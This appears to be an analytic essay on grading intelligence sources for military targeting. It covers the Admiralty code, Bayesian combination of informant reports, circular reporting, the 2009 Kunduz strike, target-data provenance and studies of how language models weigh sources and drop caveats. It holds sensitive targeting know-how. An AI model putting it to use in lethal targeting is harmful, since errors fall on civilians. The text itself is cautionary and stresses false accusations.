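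A reader who sees only the grades cannot tell the deputy's report from the shopkeeper's, because the code doesn't record whether a source has a stake in what he reports. The analyst could lower the deputy to C, since motive is supposed to count toward the letter. But a reader would not know whether the C reflected a motive or a patchy record. The lower letter would also reduce the weight given to his reports about roadside bombs, which he has no reason to lie about.

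A plain sentence such as "Source wants this man's job for his brother" would be more useful. American intelligence agencies already require something similar when analysts cite open sources. According to Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a software vendor's account of the rule, analysts must briefly describe whatever affects the source's quality or credibility. An army could ask the same of people who handle informants, provided the sentence stays attached when the report enters a target database.

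### How officers and analysts use the code

In an American field exercise in the 1960s, soldiers sent reports through a computerised command system. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades on these reports, and Samet (1975) summarises their results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the grades that people assigned, 74% were B2. In 87% of cases the letter and number matched in rank, as in A1, B2 or C3.

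If three reports in four are B2, the grade does little to help a reader choose between them. Most reports in the exercise may have been good. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who contributed to SAS-114, a NATO research group on communicating uncertainty in intelligence, suggested another explanation in 2019, that graders are comfortable giving B2 because it presents the report as useful without sounding overconfident.

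Baker and Mace then compared grades from officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school about one time in seven on the letter and about half the time on the number. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their grades. The number may be harder to assign because the grader must know what other evidence exists, while the letter depends mostly on the source's history.

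Samet's own experiment tested how 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course read the grades. They did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. He excluded another 12 officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results may make the code look easier to use than it is.

In one task the captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day. They then estimated the probability of an attack for each combination of letter and number, leaving out F and 6. Some of their average answers were:

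| Grade | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A1 | 96% |
| C1 | 87% |
| B2 | 81% |
| E1 | About 75% |
| A3 | 74% |
| C3 | 60% |
| A5 | 38% |
| E5 | 14% |

The number affected the estimate much more than the letter did. One step down in the number lowered the estimate by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the letter. When the captains had to choose between a report with the better letter and one with the better number, they chose the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

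The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on the probability each one implied. One captain took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that a report was true, while another took it to mean 80%. The answers for "possibly true" covered the same range. A colonel who would strike at 75% and wait at 50% could therefore make either decision on the same C3 report, depending on who explained the grade.

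Most captains did not treat the two scales as separate either. Samet gave them a grade on one scale and asked how likely each grade on the other was. Only 10 of the 37 answered as if the grades were independent. The rest expected a good letter to come with a good number.

Samet considered this reasonable. If an analyst knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the source's record is the best available guide to whether the report is true. But the number then repeats the information in the letter, so a reader who treats B2 as two separate favourable findings counts the source's record twice.

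*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people interpret conflicting grades. The first involved 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and Britain, and the second involved 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades with no report attached and rated them from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and likelihood of use. About 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the grading scales.

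The analysts thought E1 information was somewhat more likely to be accurate than A5 information, while the non-experts saw no clear difference. Yet both groups rated A5 information as more trustworthy, even though they were asked about the information, not the source. An officer who asks "Can we trust this?" may get a different answer from one who asks "Is this true?" The raters' willingness to use information depended most consistently on how accurate they thought it was.

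Samet's captains saw a far larger gap between E1 and A5. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the difference in method may matter, because Samet attached the grades to a plausible report while they showed the grades alone. Neither method fully resembles an analyst's work, in which the report's contents and the rest of the file affect the judgement.

A5 and E1 reports call for different checks. An A5 report might be wrong, or the trusted source might be the first to notice a change, so an analyst should look for newer evidence. An E1 report is credible almost entirely because other sources confirm it, so the analyst should find out whether those sources are independent of the original source and of one another.

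Kelly and colleagues also asked people to rate the same grades twice to test their consistency. Analysts were most consistent on moderately mismatched grades such as A3, and less consistent on both matching grades and extreme conflicts. Non-experts were clearly more consistent on moderate mismatches than on extreme conflicts, but not clearly more consistent than on matching grades. Mandel and colleagues had reported in 2023 that people were most consistent on matching grades, but that result disappeared when Kelly and colleagues reanalysed the data with a different measure of error. An abstract of an earlier version of Kelly and colleagues' 2025 paper still gives the older conclusion, but it is not a separate study. The evidence is therefore too weak to say that conflicting grades make readers less consistent.

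### Letters or probabilities

Samet proposed replacing the pair of grades with one number for how likely the report is to be true. The grader would consider the source's record, other reports, the situation, and the time and place. People who understand percentages interpret "a 70% chance that there are rifles in the farmhouse" in roughly the same way, but they evidently differ on what C3 means. NATO analysts had already argued in 1970 that numbers would work across languages and suit automated systems. Of Samet's 37 captains, 21 also wanted a single scale, though more of them preferred a mixture of words and numbers to numbers alone.

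The main objection is false precision. An analyst who writes "73%" may only have a feeling that the report is more likely true than not, but a commander may assume that somebody calculated the figure. Software makes the problem worse if it multiplies that guess by several others and prints the result to two decimal places.

But letter grades still involve a guess at the probability, and they can hide disagreement, as they did when one captain thought C meant 40% and another thought it meant 80%. An analyst can avoid false precision by giving a range, such as "between 50% and 75%", and explaining what would narrow it.

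Checking whether the percentages are well calibrated is harder. A grader is well calibrated if about 70% of the reports she rates at 70% turn out to be true. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains that this is difficult to check in national security because important events are rare and practitioners seldom state their uncertainty explicitly.

An army could check its tip graders more easily than its strategists because tips are more common than wars, but it would still need many cases. If a well-calibrated grader rates 20 independent reports at 70%, between 11 and 17 of them will be true about nine times in ten. If another grader gives the same rating to reports that are true 80% of the time, an average of 16 in 20 will be true, so 20 cases are too few to reliably distinguish the two graders. The army also has to find out whether the reports it did not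 act on were true, or it will test the graders only on reports that looked convincing.

The experiments by Samet and by Kelly and colleagues measured what people thought the grades meant, not how often graded reports were true. Samet's 81% for B2 is the average opinion of 37 captains, so it would be a mistake to enter it into targeting software as the measured accuracy of B2 reports.

A single number also loses information that an analyst needs. Samet's captains took both A3 and E1 to mean a probability of about 75%. But an A3 report mainly needs a second source, while an E1 report already has confirmation, and someone should check whether that confirmation is independent. An analyst who saw only "75%" would not know which to do.

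It is better to keep the source's letter, the report's number and a sentence about any stake the source has, and to add a probability range. The commander can then see from the ratings where the doubt comes from, and from the range how large it is. Samet himself wanted to keep source reliability on file for managing collection. He also suggested rating a source separately for each kind of information, so that an army could trust the deputy police chief on bombs and doubt him on the water board. This takes more work per report, and a busy analyst may fill the extra fields with the first values that come to mind.

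### What grade a model's output should carry

The 2003 NATO standard and the 2006 US manual were meant for people and sensors, and both predate the use of language models to draft briefings. An army that lets a model summarise reports has to decide whether to grade the summary separately.

A model's summary should not get its own source letter, because the model is not a witness. A model that summarises the farmhouse call has not seen any boxes or rifles. If the original report was graded F6, a sentence based on it should also carry F6, however accurate the model's summaries usually are. A paragraph that draws on a B2 report and an F5 report should keep both grades, each attached to the sentence based on that report. Averaging them would make the weak report look better and the strong one look worse.

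An army can separately measure how faithfully the model summarises. Suppose a C3 report has a 60% chance of being true, and the model reproduces its meaning correctly 95% of the time. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to whether the report is true, the chance that the summary is both faithful and true is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. A perfect summariser would raise this only to 60%, because most of the doubt comes from the report.

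A reliability grade makes more sense for a vision model that detects a truck in an image, because the model interprets a new image instead of repeating a person's report. Testers can build up a record for it, as they can for an informant. But a single grade for the whole model would hide how much its accuracy varies with conditions. Maven's accuracy reportedly dropped in bad weather, for example, which would justify different grades on clear and foggy days. The grade should come from tests in similar conditions, not from the model's own confidence score. Grading by confidence would have given an excellent grade to the Air Force's experimental targeting system, which was overconfident.

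Agreement between a model and a report also does not always justify a grade of 1. If the model used the report, or if the same analyst labelled its training images and wrote the database entry, they may agree only because they share a mistake.

Developers might also train a model to assign the grades, but it would learn from past graders, including their habits. In the 1960s exercise, a program that always answered "B2" would have matched the human graders in 74% of cases. Testers should therefore compare a model's grades with what later turned out to be true, and check separately that it can recognise a bad report.

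### Kunduz, 2009

A German-ordered air strike in Afghanistan shows how one man's claim can look confirmed when he has a good record and video matches what he said. The most useful public account is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), which identifies the officers only by initials.

On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents brought in people from nearby villages to drain some of the fuel and free the trucks.

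An informant told the base about the hijacking at around 8 p.m. A surveillance aircraft found the tankers shortly after midnight, and its video showed vehicles and many people beside them. At about 12.30 a.m. the informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there. His description matched the video.

The aircraft then ran low on fuel and left. Headquarters would send a replacement only for troops in contact with the enemy, so the German commander, Colonel K., declared contact although there was none in the literal sense. Two American F-15s arrived at about 1.10 a.m. The pilots suggested flying low over the sandbank to scatter the crowd, but the colonel refused. On his order, the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1.49 a.m.

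The bombs killed two of Abdul Hanan's sons, who were twelve and eight. Nobody has established the total number of victims. German prosecutors thought the strike had probably killed or injured about fifty people, most of them Taliban. The German government paid 11 injured people and the families of 91 people who were killed.

The prosecutors concluded that Colonel K. had no reason to doubt the informant. He had worked with the man a few days earlier, and the information had been reliable. Captain X., who dealt with the informant that night, also considered him reliable. The colonel had at least seven calls made to ask what was happening and whether only insurgents were present.

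The Court's account of the night and of the prosecutors' reasoning gives no Admiralty grade for the informant or his report. The prosecutors assessed an "Intelligence Evaluation Matrix" among other documents, but the account does not explain how anyone applied it to him. They also said that most of the factual information was classified. Other records, including those of the German parliament's inquiry, may contain a grade, so the Court's account does not establish whether he was graded or how well.

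His known record suggests a B or a C, but it matters more which of his statements was being graded. The aircraft had filmed the tankers on the sandbank, so his claim that they were there deserved a 1, but his claim that no civilians were there did not. The video confirmed the place and the number of people but not who they were. Taliban fighters dressed like civilians, so the pilots could not tell from above whether villagers were in the crowd.

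The seven calls did not supply the missing confirmation either, because each answer came from the same informant. Captain X. passed each one on after going to see the interpreter. Repeated calls can reveal a change on the ground or catch a liar who contradicts himself, but they cannot correct a mistake the informant keeps making, such as taking villagers for fighters in the dark. If a database had logged each call as a separate report, the claim would have appeared to have seven sources.

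The prosecutors gave other reasons to expect no civilians: the late hour, the distance of at least 850 metres to the nearest village and the insurgents' control of the area. A recent intelligence warning also described a planned attack on the base using vehicles packed with explosives, so the informant's story fitted what the officers already feared. A grader could have defended a 2 or a 3 for the claim on those grounds. But the evidence could be read differently. The prosecutors thought Ramadan made civilians less likely to be out at that time, while Hanan's side argued that many were outside because it was Ramadan.

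Hanan also alleged that the informant had not been at the sandbank. A German appeal court said he had not offered suitable evidence for this and dismissed his case on formal grounds. If Hanan was right, the claim about civilians was second-hand, which should have lowered its grade. The Court's account gives no evidence that the informant lied or had a stake in the strike.

The European Court held unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life (press release, *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend*, 2021). The case concerned how Germany had investigated the deaths, so the ruling is not evidence that the informant's statement was accurate. The prosecutors accepted that the strike had killed civilians, including people who were helping to free the tankers or taking fuel for themselves.

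## Combining graded reports into a probability

An officer considering a target usually has several graded reports and needs to know how likely it is, given all of them, that the target is a fighter. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the reports into a single probability. It requires the base rate, which is how common fighters are in the population. It also requires how often each source names a man who is a fighter and how often he names a man who is not, which is his false-accusation rate.

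### One report about one man

The numbers in this example are invented. A district has 1,000 men, of whom 20 are fighters, so the base rate is 2%. An informant names 80% of the fighters and 10% of the other men. That comes to 16 fighters and 98 others, or 114 men. If the army knows nothing else about a man he names, the chance that the man is a fighter is 16 in 114, or about 14%.

The calculation is quicker in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Before the report, the odds that the man is a fighter are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The informant names 80% of fighters and 10% of non-fighters, so his report is eight times as likely if the man is a fighter as if he is not. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 49, which is a probability of 8 ÷ (8 + 49), or about 14% as before.

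The shortcut follows from Bayes' rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(fighter | report) = P(report | fighter) × P(fighter) ÷ P(report)

P(not fighter | report) = P(report | not fighter) × P(not fighter) ÷ P(report)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(report), which leaves:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

This informant judges 898 of the 1,000 men correctly, but about six in seven of the men he names are not fighters. Non-fighters outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so wrongly naming even 10% of them produces far more false accusations than true ones.

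### How the base rate and the errors change the answer

The same report gives a different probability in another population. The informant's report would raise the chance that the man is a fighter to 67% if 20% of the men were fighters, but only to 1.6% if 0.2% were.

An officer therefore has to decide whether to treat the man as one of the district's 1,000 men or as one of the 30 whom patrols have met near a disused mill at night, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The officer should not choose the more suspicious group because of the report itself, since that would count the report twice. The army makes the same mistake if it estimates the number of fighters from the number of tips it receives.

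Reducing false accusations helps more than finding every fighter. If the informant named all 20 fighters instead of 16, the chance that a man he named was a fighter would rise from 14% to 17%. If he still named 16 but halved his false-accusation rate to 5%, it would rise to 25%. An army that records only the fighters its informants found lacks the more useful information, which is how often they falsely accused someone.

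A source's silence is also evidence. Suppose the army asks a second informant, equally good and unconnected with the first, about the same man, and the informant does not accuse him. This informant would stay silent about 20% of fighters and 90% of other men, so the chance that the man is a fighter falls from 14% to 3.5%. A database that stores only accusations would still show 14%.

### A source with a grudge

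Suppose the first informant is in a lawsuit with the man he names and would accuse him 40% of the time even if the man were not a fighter. The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 2, and the report raises the chance that the man is a fighter from 2% to only about 4%.

A grudge against one man in 1,000 barely changes the informant's general record, and he may well deserve the B that his handler gave him. But the grudge raises his false-accusation rate for that man, and an average over everyone he has reported on would hide the increase.

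Nobody could measure the 40%, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. A rate of 20% would give a chance of about 8%, and a rate of 60% about 3%. If the informant were equally likely to accuse the man whether or not he was a fighter, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the report would not change the probability.

An informant's personal stake can also make his report stronger. An informant who wants to protect his friend might name him 20% of the time if the friend were a fighter and 1% of the time if he were not. He would fail to name most of his friends who are fighters, but when he does name a friend, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the chance that the friend is a fighter is 29%.

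### When a second report counts

If a second informant of the same quality also names the man, and neither has a grudge, the army can multiply the odds by 8 again. The odds become 64 to 49, or a chance of about 57%.

That step is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated. Among fighters, and separately among non-fighters, the fact that one source names a man must not make the other more likely to name him. Two good sources will often agree because both have seen the truth, so agreement alone does not show that they are connected.

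Someone who repeats whatever the first informant says adds no evidence. He would name this man whether or not the man was a fighter, so the repeated report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance that the man is a fighter stays at 14%.

If the second informant copies half the time and otherwise judges for himself, he will name the man 90% of the time if the man is a fighter (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 55% of the time if the man is not (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), so his likelihood ratio is about 1.6. The table gives the result for other rates of copying.

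| How often the second informant copies | Likelihood ratio of his report | Chance that the man is a fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 57% |
| One time in ten | 4.3 | 41% |
| Half the time | 1.6 | 21% |
| Nine times in ten | 1.1 | 15% |
| Always | 1 | 14% |

Even occasional copying does a lot of damage. An independent informant would rarely repeat a false accusation, but a copyist repeats all of them.

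Sources can make the same mistake without copying each other. Two soldiers on the same dark ridge may both mistake shovels for rifles. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve. If the errors of *k* sources have correlation *ρ*, the sources count as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, three sources count as 1.9 and ten count as 2.7. The total never exceeds 3.3, however many sources there are, so a tenth villager repeating what the whole village believes adds very little.

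Yes-or-no reports behave similarly. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports, each right 65% of the time and with a correlation of 0.3, are worth 1.7 independent ones. The second report adds about half as much as an independent one would, and the third adds less than a fifth.

### Tests for circular reporting

American officials cited several sources before 2003 for the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, although most of the information came from one informant. The basic remedy for circular reporting is to ask each source how they know, trace the report back to whoever saw what it describes, and count those observers. "People say so" and "my cousin told me" are useful answers because the analyst learns from them whom to ask next.

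The wording of a question can make a second report a copy of the first. If an officer asks a second informant whether a certain man is a fighter, the officer has already supplied the name. It is better to ask which people in the district have recently had armed visitors, or to put the man's name in a list with nine others.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct details. Suppose an observer gets a car's number plate wrong one time in ten, and there are 20 equally likely ways to get it wrong. Two independent observers will report the same wrong plate about once in 2,000 cases, whereas an observer and someone who copies him will do so once in ten. A shared wrong plate is 200 times as probable if one report is a copy. A shared correct plate is only about 1.1 times as probable, so it is very weak evidence of copying.

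Shared wrong dates and unusual spellings are also evidence of copying. A translator or language model that corrects the spelling removes that evidence, so analysts need the original wording.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove that if the same text could have come from one origin or from several, no method that reads only the text can always tell which, so somebody needs to know where the reports came from. They also point out that two reports can be independent on one claim but not on another. If two reports contain separate sightings of a truck but the same rumour about its driver, they count as two pieces of evidence about the truck and one about the driver.

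An analyst can also test a file by removing one original statement and everything that depends on it. In the farmhouse case, removing the cousin's story removes both the call and the militia's request. That leaves a covered pickup that the vision model marked as a military truck.

If nobody can trace the origin, the analyst should report both results: 14% if the second report is a copy and 57% if it is independent. Reporting a single figure of 21% instead would suggest that someone had measured how often the source copies.

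### Confirming a vehicle and confirming a fighter

Suppose the informant adds that the man drives a white pickup, and a drone finds one outside the man's house. The informant was right about the vehicle, but that is evidence that the man is a fighter only to the extent that the informant is more likely to be right about the vehicle if the man is a fighter than if he isn't.

The informant may know most of the people he falsely accuses, and so be able to describe their vehicles. Suppose he describes the vehicle correctly in all 16 true accusations and in 90% of the 98 false ones. Counting only the accusations with a correct description leaves 16 true ones and about 88 false ones, so sighting the described vehicle raises the chance that an accusation is true from 14% to only 15%.

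If the false accusations were mostly guesses about strangers, the informant might get the vehicle right in only 10% of them, and the same sighting would raise the chance to 62%. The sighting therefore counts for little when the likely false accuser is a neighbour.

As at Kunduz, video can confirm a detail without showing who is a fighter, so analysts should look for something that would be rare if the accusation were false. For example, the informant might say in advance that the man will take supplies to a known fighters' camp on Thursday night. If a drone would see half of all fighters make such a trip but only 1% of other men, seeing him make it would raise the chance that he is a fighter from 14% to 89%. He could still be a farmer who is carrying food to the camp because the fighters have threatened him.

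### Turning an Admiralty grade into a number

Software cannot calculate with a verbal grade like "usually reliable" (B), so a developer may be tempted to replace each letter with a number, such as 0.85 for B. The developer then has to decide what the 85% is a percentage of, and each answer gives a different result for a man in the district.

| What 0.85 might mean | Chance that a man he names is a fighter |
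|---|---|
| 85% of his accusations are true in districts like this one | 85% |
| He judges 85% of fighters and 85% of other men correctly | 10% |
| He names 85% of fighters, and 1% of other men | 63% |
| He names 85% of fighters, and 40% of other men | 4% |

Calculating a likelihood ratio takes two rates, and a single number gives at most one of them. The second row derives both from one number by assuming that the source makes both kinds of mistake equally often, which may be false. Overall accuracy doesn't give both rates either. If 2% of the people in a district are fighters, a source who says that nobody there is a fighter is right 98% of the time but identifies none of the fighters.

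Even a careful record of an informant's past accusations can mislead. Suppose 85% of his accusations were true, but he made them about men whom soldiers had already detained, half of whom were fighters. His likelihood ratio was then 5.7. If he accused one of the district's 1,000 men, among whom fighters are rarer, the chance that the man was a fighter would be 10%, not 85%.

Samet's average of 81% for B2 has a similar problem, because the captains' answers already included their beliefs about how likely an attack was before the report. If software combines the 81% with its own base rate, it counts the prior chance of an attack twice.

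*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) treats credibility as the main rating, because experiments found that intelligence officers do so, and uses the source's reliability to revise it. This avoids inventing a number for each letter grade. But an officer choosing between watching a house and bombing it still needs to know whether the chance is nearer 14% or 57%.

Storing counts and calculating the two rates from them would be better. For example, if an informant wrongly accused 5 of 50 men who turned out not to be fighters, the rate is 10%, but with so few cases a standard 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%. If he names 80% of fighters, the chance that a man he accuses is a fighter could then be from 7% to 33%. Statisticians can also estimate error rates from how sources disagree, a method more common in checking training labels.

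### Whether language models use what they know about a source

A language model that condenses conflicting reports into one paragraph has to give some more prominence than others. Researchers have tested how models do this, mostly with material unrelated to war.

The exception is *WARBENCH* (2026), which tests models' decisions in 136 military scenarios. When 40% of the intelligence was contradictory, the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one line of reporting and ignore the conflict, even though all the conflicting sources looked credible. The benchmark does not measure how accurately a model would judge a particular tip, and newer models may do better.

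*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used 500 fictional, non-military scenarios to test separately whether 13 models recognised a reliable source and whether they relied on it. In one test, two sources disagreed. One source's earlier reports had been right seven times in eight, and the other's four times in eight. The researchers asked the models which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the records and asked again.

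Many of the models identified the better source almost every time, but in the main set of scenarios the swap changed the choices of GPT-6 Sol by 100 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 33, GPT-5.4 by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B by none. Zhang and colleagues did not define a correct choice. But a source that is right half the time on a two-way question has a likelihood ratio of 1, so if the claims were otherwise equal, a model should have followed the source with the better record.

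To test whether a model uses source grades, an army therefore has to change a grade and see whether the summary changes. It cannot test this by asking the model whether a B source is better than a D. It should also change the order of the reports, since moving a report within the prompt shifted one model's choices by 44 points.

Written instructions helped some models. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source and added a rule for weighing them, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 to 64 points in Qwen3.5-27B but stayed below 1 in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. They tested only three models, all from the same family.

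Other experiments tested how models respond to different types of source. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that no tested model consistently filtered out untrustworthy sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 openly available models on conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The models generally favoured information from governments, followed by newspapers, over information from private individuals and social media users. In an intelligence file, this preference could lead a model to give a ministry's second-hand claim more weight than the account of a villager who was there.

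Schuster and colleagues also let the models answer that the question could not be settled. Although the prompts gave no basis for choosing, nine of the 13 models assigned that answer a probability below 13% when the facts came with named sources.

A model also has to identify from the text why a source is in a position to know, for example that an informant delivers bread to the house in question and isn't just "a local man". Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (2026) tested how well models could record who said what in news articles. They did well on sources' names and titles, but the best score for recording what qualified a source to speak was 56%.

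### Whether language models notice repetition

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn a model's preference for a government source. The models' probabilities shifted towards a claim by about 34 points on average when two social media users made it in separate tables, and by 30 points when one user's table appeared twice. When the two users shared a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people making the claim.

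Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not remove it. Further training worked better. In one small model it cut the effect by up to 79% and kept at least 72% of the original preference between sources.

The way a database divides its records can also affect the probability a model assigns to an answer. Liu and colleagues gave four small models 160 words from one source on an everyday disputed question, either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points. Merging the words of four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. By analogy, a clerk who saves one long interview as four entries may unintentionally make the informant more persuasive.

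The strongest recent models can avoid double counting when a prompt contains all the necessary numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models invented yes-or-no problems, each with six reports from two sources. The prompts stated the base rate, how often each report was right and how closely reports from the same source were linked. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three pure copies as worth 2.9 independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna underweighted most of the evidence.

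Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When reports from the same source were in fact independent, the best models' answers went from almost exact to typically wrong by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. An army that wants to add such a rule should first compare the same model's answers with and without it, using reports whose origins are known.

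Real intelligence files do not record how closely two informants are linked. The experiment therefore shows that some models can do the arithmetic, but not that they can find such links, such as a caller and a militia commander having heard a story from the same cousin. An ordinary program can also do the arithmetic, and Shao and colleagues used one to calculate the exact answers. It would be sensible to have a language model extract who saw what, an analyst check the extraction, and the program calculate the result.

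### Whether summaries keep the doubts

A caveat in a report often contains information needed to calculate the probability. "My cousin told me" bears on whether the report is independent of others, and "perhaps two weeks ago" bears on whether the claim is still true. The experiments on what happens to such phrases used medical and scientific texts, not intelligence reports.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) studied shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Compression mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt. Formal expressions of doubt increased in some conditions, but not by enough to offset the loss. Informants usually speak conversationally, so their doubts may be the most likely to disappear when their reports are shortened. However, the study covered only one language and one subject.

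Summaries can also make a claim broader than the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined summaries of scientific abstracts in which narrow findings had become general conclusions. Asking the models to be accurate raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of about 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.3. Adding "be accurate" to a prompt therefore may not protect a caveat.

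*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models tended to sound decisive rather than express uncertainty. In one study, models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe. If that carries over to targeting, models would be most likely to leave out their uncertainty when a mistake could kill someone.

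None of these experiments gave a model conflicting tips from informants about a target and checked which doubts the model preserved. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on related tasks, found no study in which a model fully met the standard of traceable claims, calibrated confidence and visible disagreements between sources. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit poses the research question of how to verify that summaries can be traced to their sources.

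An army could run a basic version of the missing test itself. Analysts would take 100 old reports, mark every phrase that indicates second-hand knowledge, an uncertain date or a possible motive, and have the model summarise the reports in batches. They would then count how many of the marked points a reader could still find in the summaries. The batches should include reports that contradict one another and reports that trace back to a single source, because a model that keeps caveats when summarising one report may drop them when reconciling several.

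## Recording the origin and age of target data

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what people or software have done to it since. Targeting staff need it to spot outdated statements and to find every copy of a statement that turns out to be false. A summary that leaves out "perhaps two weeks ago" also does less harm if its reader can open the original record and find the date.

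### What a provenance record holds

The table lists the fields of a usable provenance record and fills them in for the invented farmhouse case.

| Field | What it holds | Farmhouse entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | Whoever observed the thing, and everyone who passed the report on | The caller's cousin, through the caller |
| Date of observation | When the source saw it | About two weeks before the call |
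| Date of entry | When someone put it in the database | The day of the call |
| Grade | The Admiralty grade, and a sentence on any stake | F6; the caller is in court with the farmer |
| Later changes | Who changed what, when and why | The analyst chose "weapons store" because the menu had no "possible weapons store" |
| Dependent records | Everything that relies on the statement | The briefing line, the militia's request and the entry on the target list |
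| Expiry date | The date after which staff need a new observation | One week after the sighting, so already past |
| Unresolved objections | Doubts that nobody has answered, and who has to answer them | Nobody saw inside the boxes |

Software can fill in the date of entry automatically, but someone has to ask for the date of observation. The date of last review is no substitute, because an analyst who opens a ten-year-old entry to correct the spelling of a street has reviewed the entry without learning anything new about the building.

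Handlers won't put an informant's name in a database that thousands of people can read. They can use a code instead, as long as every agency uses the same code for the same person. Otherwise, one informant will look like several different people.

Recording these details takes time, and a call-taker who has to complete eight fields may invent a date to finish the form. The form should therefore accept "unknown", and staff should treat a statement with an unknown date as old.

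### Setting an expiry date

Suppose 2% of the sites on a target list change use each year and nobody updates the list. After seven years, about 87% of the sites (0.98⁷) would still have their original use. The other 13% of the records would be wrong, or about 130 on a list of 1,000 targets.

The result depends heavily on the rate of change:

| Age of the record | 0.5% change each year | 2% change each year | 5% change each year |
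|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
| 3 years | 1.5% | 6% | 14% |
| 7 years | 3.4% | 13% | 30% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 33% | 64% |

All three rates are invented, and a single rate would not suit every kind of site. A missile silo rarely becomes anything else, while a rented warehouse may have a new tenant every year. The calculation also assumes that every entry was correct when it was recorded. Some changes don't affect whether a site is a military target, such as when a barracks becomes an ammunition depot.

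A commander can use the same calculation to set an expiry date for each record. If she accepts at most a 5% chance that a record is out of date, a site record with a 2% yearly chance of going out of date expires after about two and a half years, and one with a 5% yearly chance expires after one year. A report of where a man is sleeping may expire by the next evening.

When a record expires, the site should stay off the strike list until somebody has checked it again, but the record should be kept, since most expired records are still correct. Staff will want to override this rule if they find on the eve of a war that a thousand records have expired. Checking 1,000 sites every two and a half years means checking about eight a week in peacetime, which is much easier than checking them all at once.

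### Corrections and withdrawals

A correction has to reach every record that relies on the old statement. Suppose the cousin admits that he never saw any boxes:

1. An analyst marks the cousin's original statement as withdrawn and gives the reason.
2. The software follows the list of dependent records, then the lists attached to those records, until it has found them all.
3. It suspends each one, which takes the farmhouse off the target list at once.
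4. It notifies everyone who has opened any of them, and anyone planning a strike has to acknowledge the notice.
5. An analyst decides what each suspended record is worth without the cousin.

The last step is necessary because other evidence may support the record. If two independent informants had accused the man in the earlier district example, withdrawing one accusation would lower the chance that he is a fighter from 57% to 14%. The withdrawn statement should also stay on file, marked as withdrawn, so that someone who finds a printed copy can look up what happened to it.

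Even a small rate of missed links leaves bad copies in use. Suppose three documents use a report and three more use each of those, making 12 dependent records. If the report is withdrawn and each link passes on the withdrawal nine times in ten, about two of the 12 records will miss it on average. When a language model condenses several reports into a briefing line, the line needs those reports' identifiers attached, or the search for affected records will stop there.

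A model trained on the withdrawn statement is harder to correct, because deleting the statement from the training data does not remove its effect on the model. The developers generally have to retrain the model, or at least test whether the statement made a difference.

### The Iraqi mobile-laboratory sources

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American agency warned that a source was a fabricator but left his report in circulation. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, described the case in its 2005 report.

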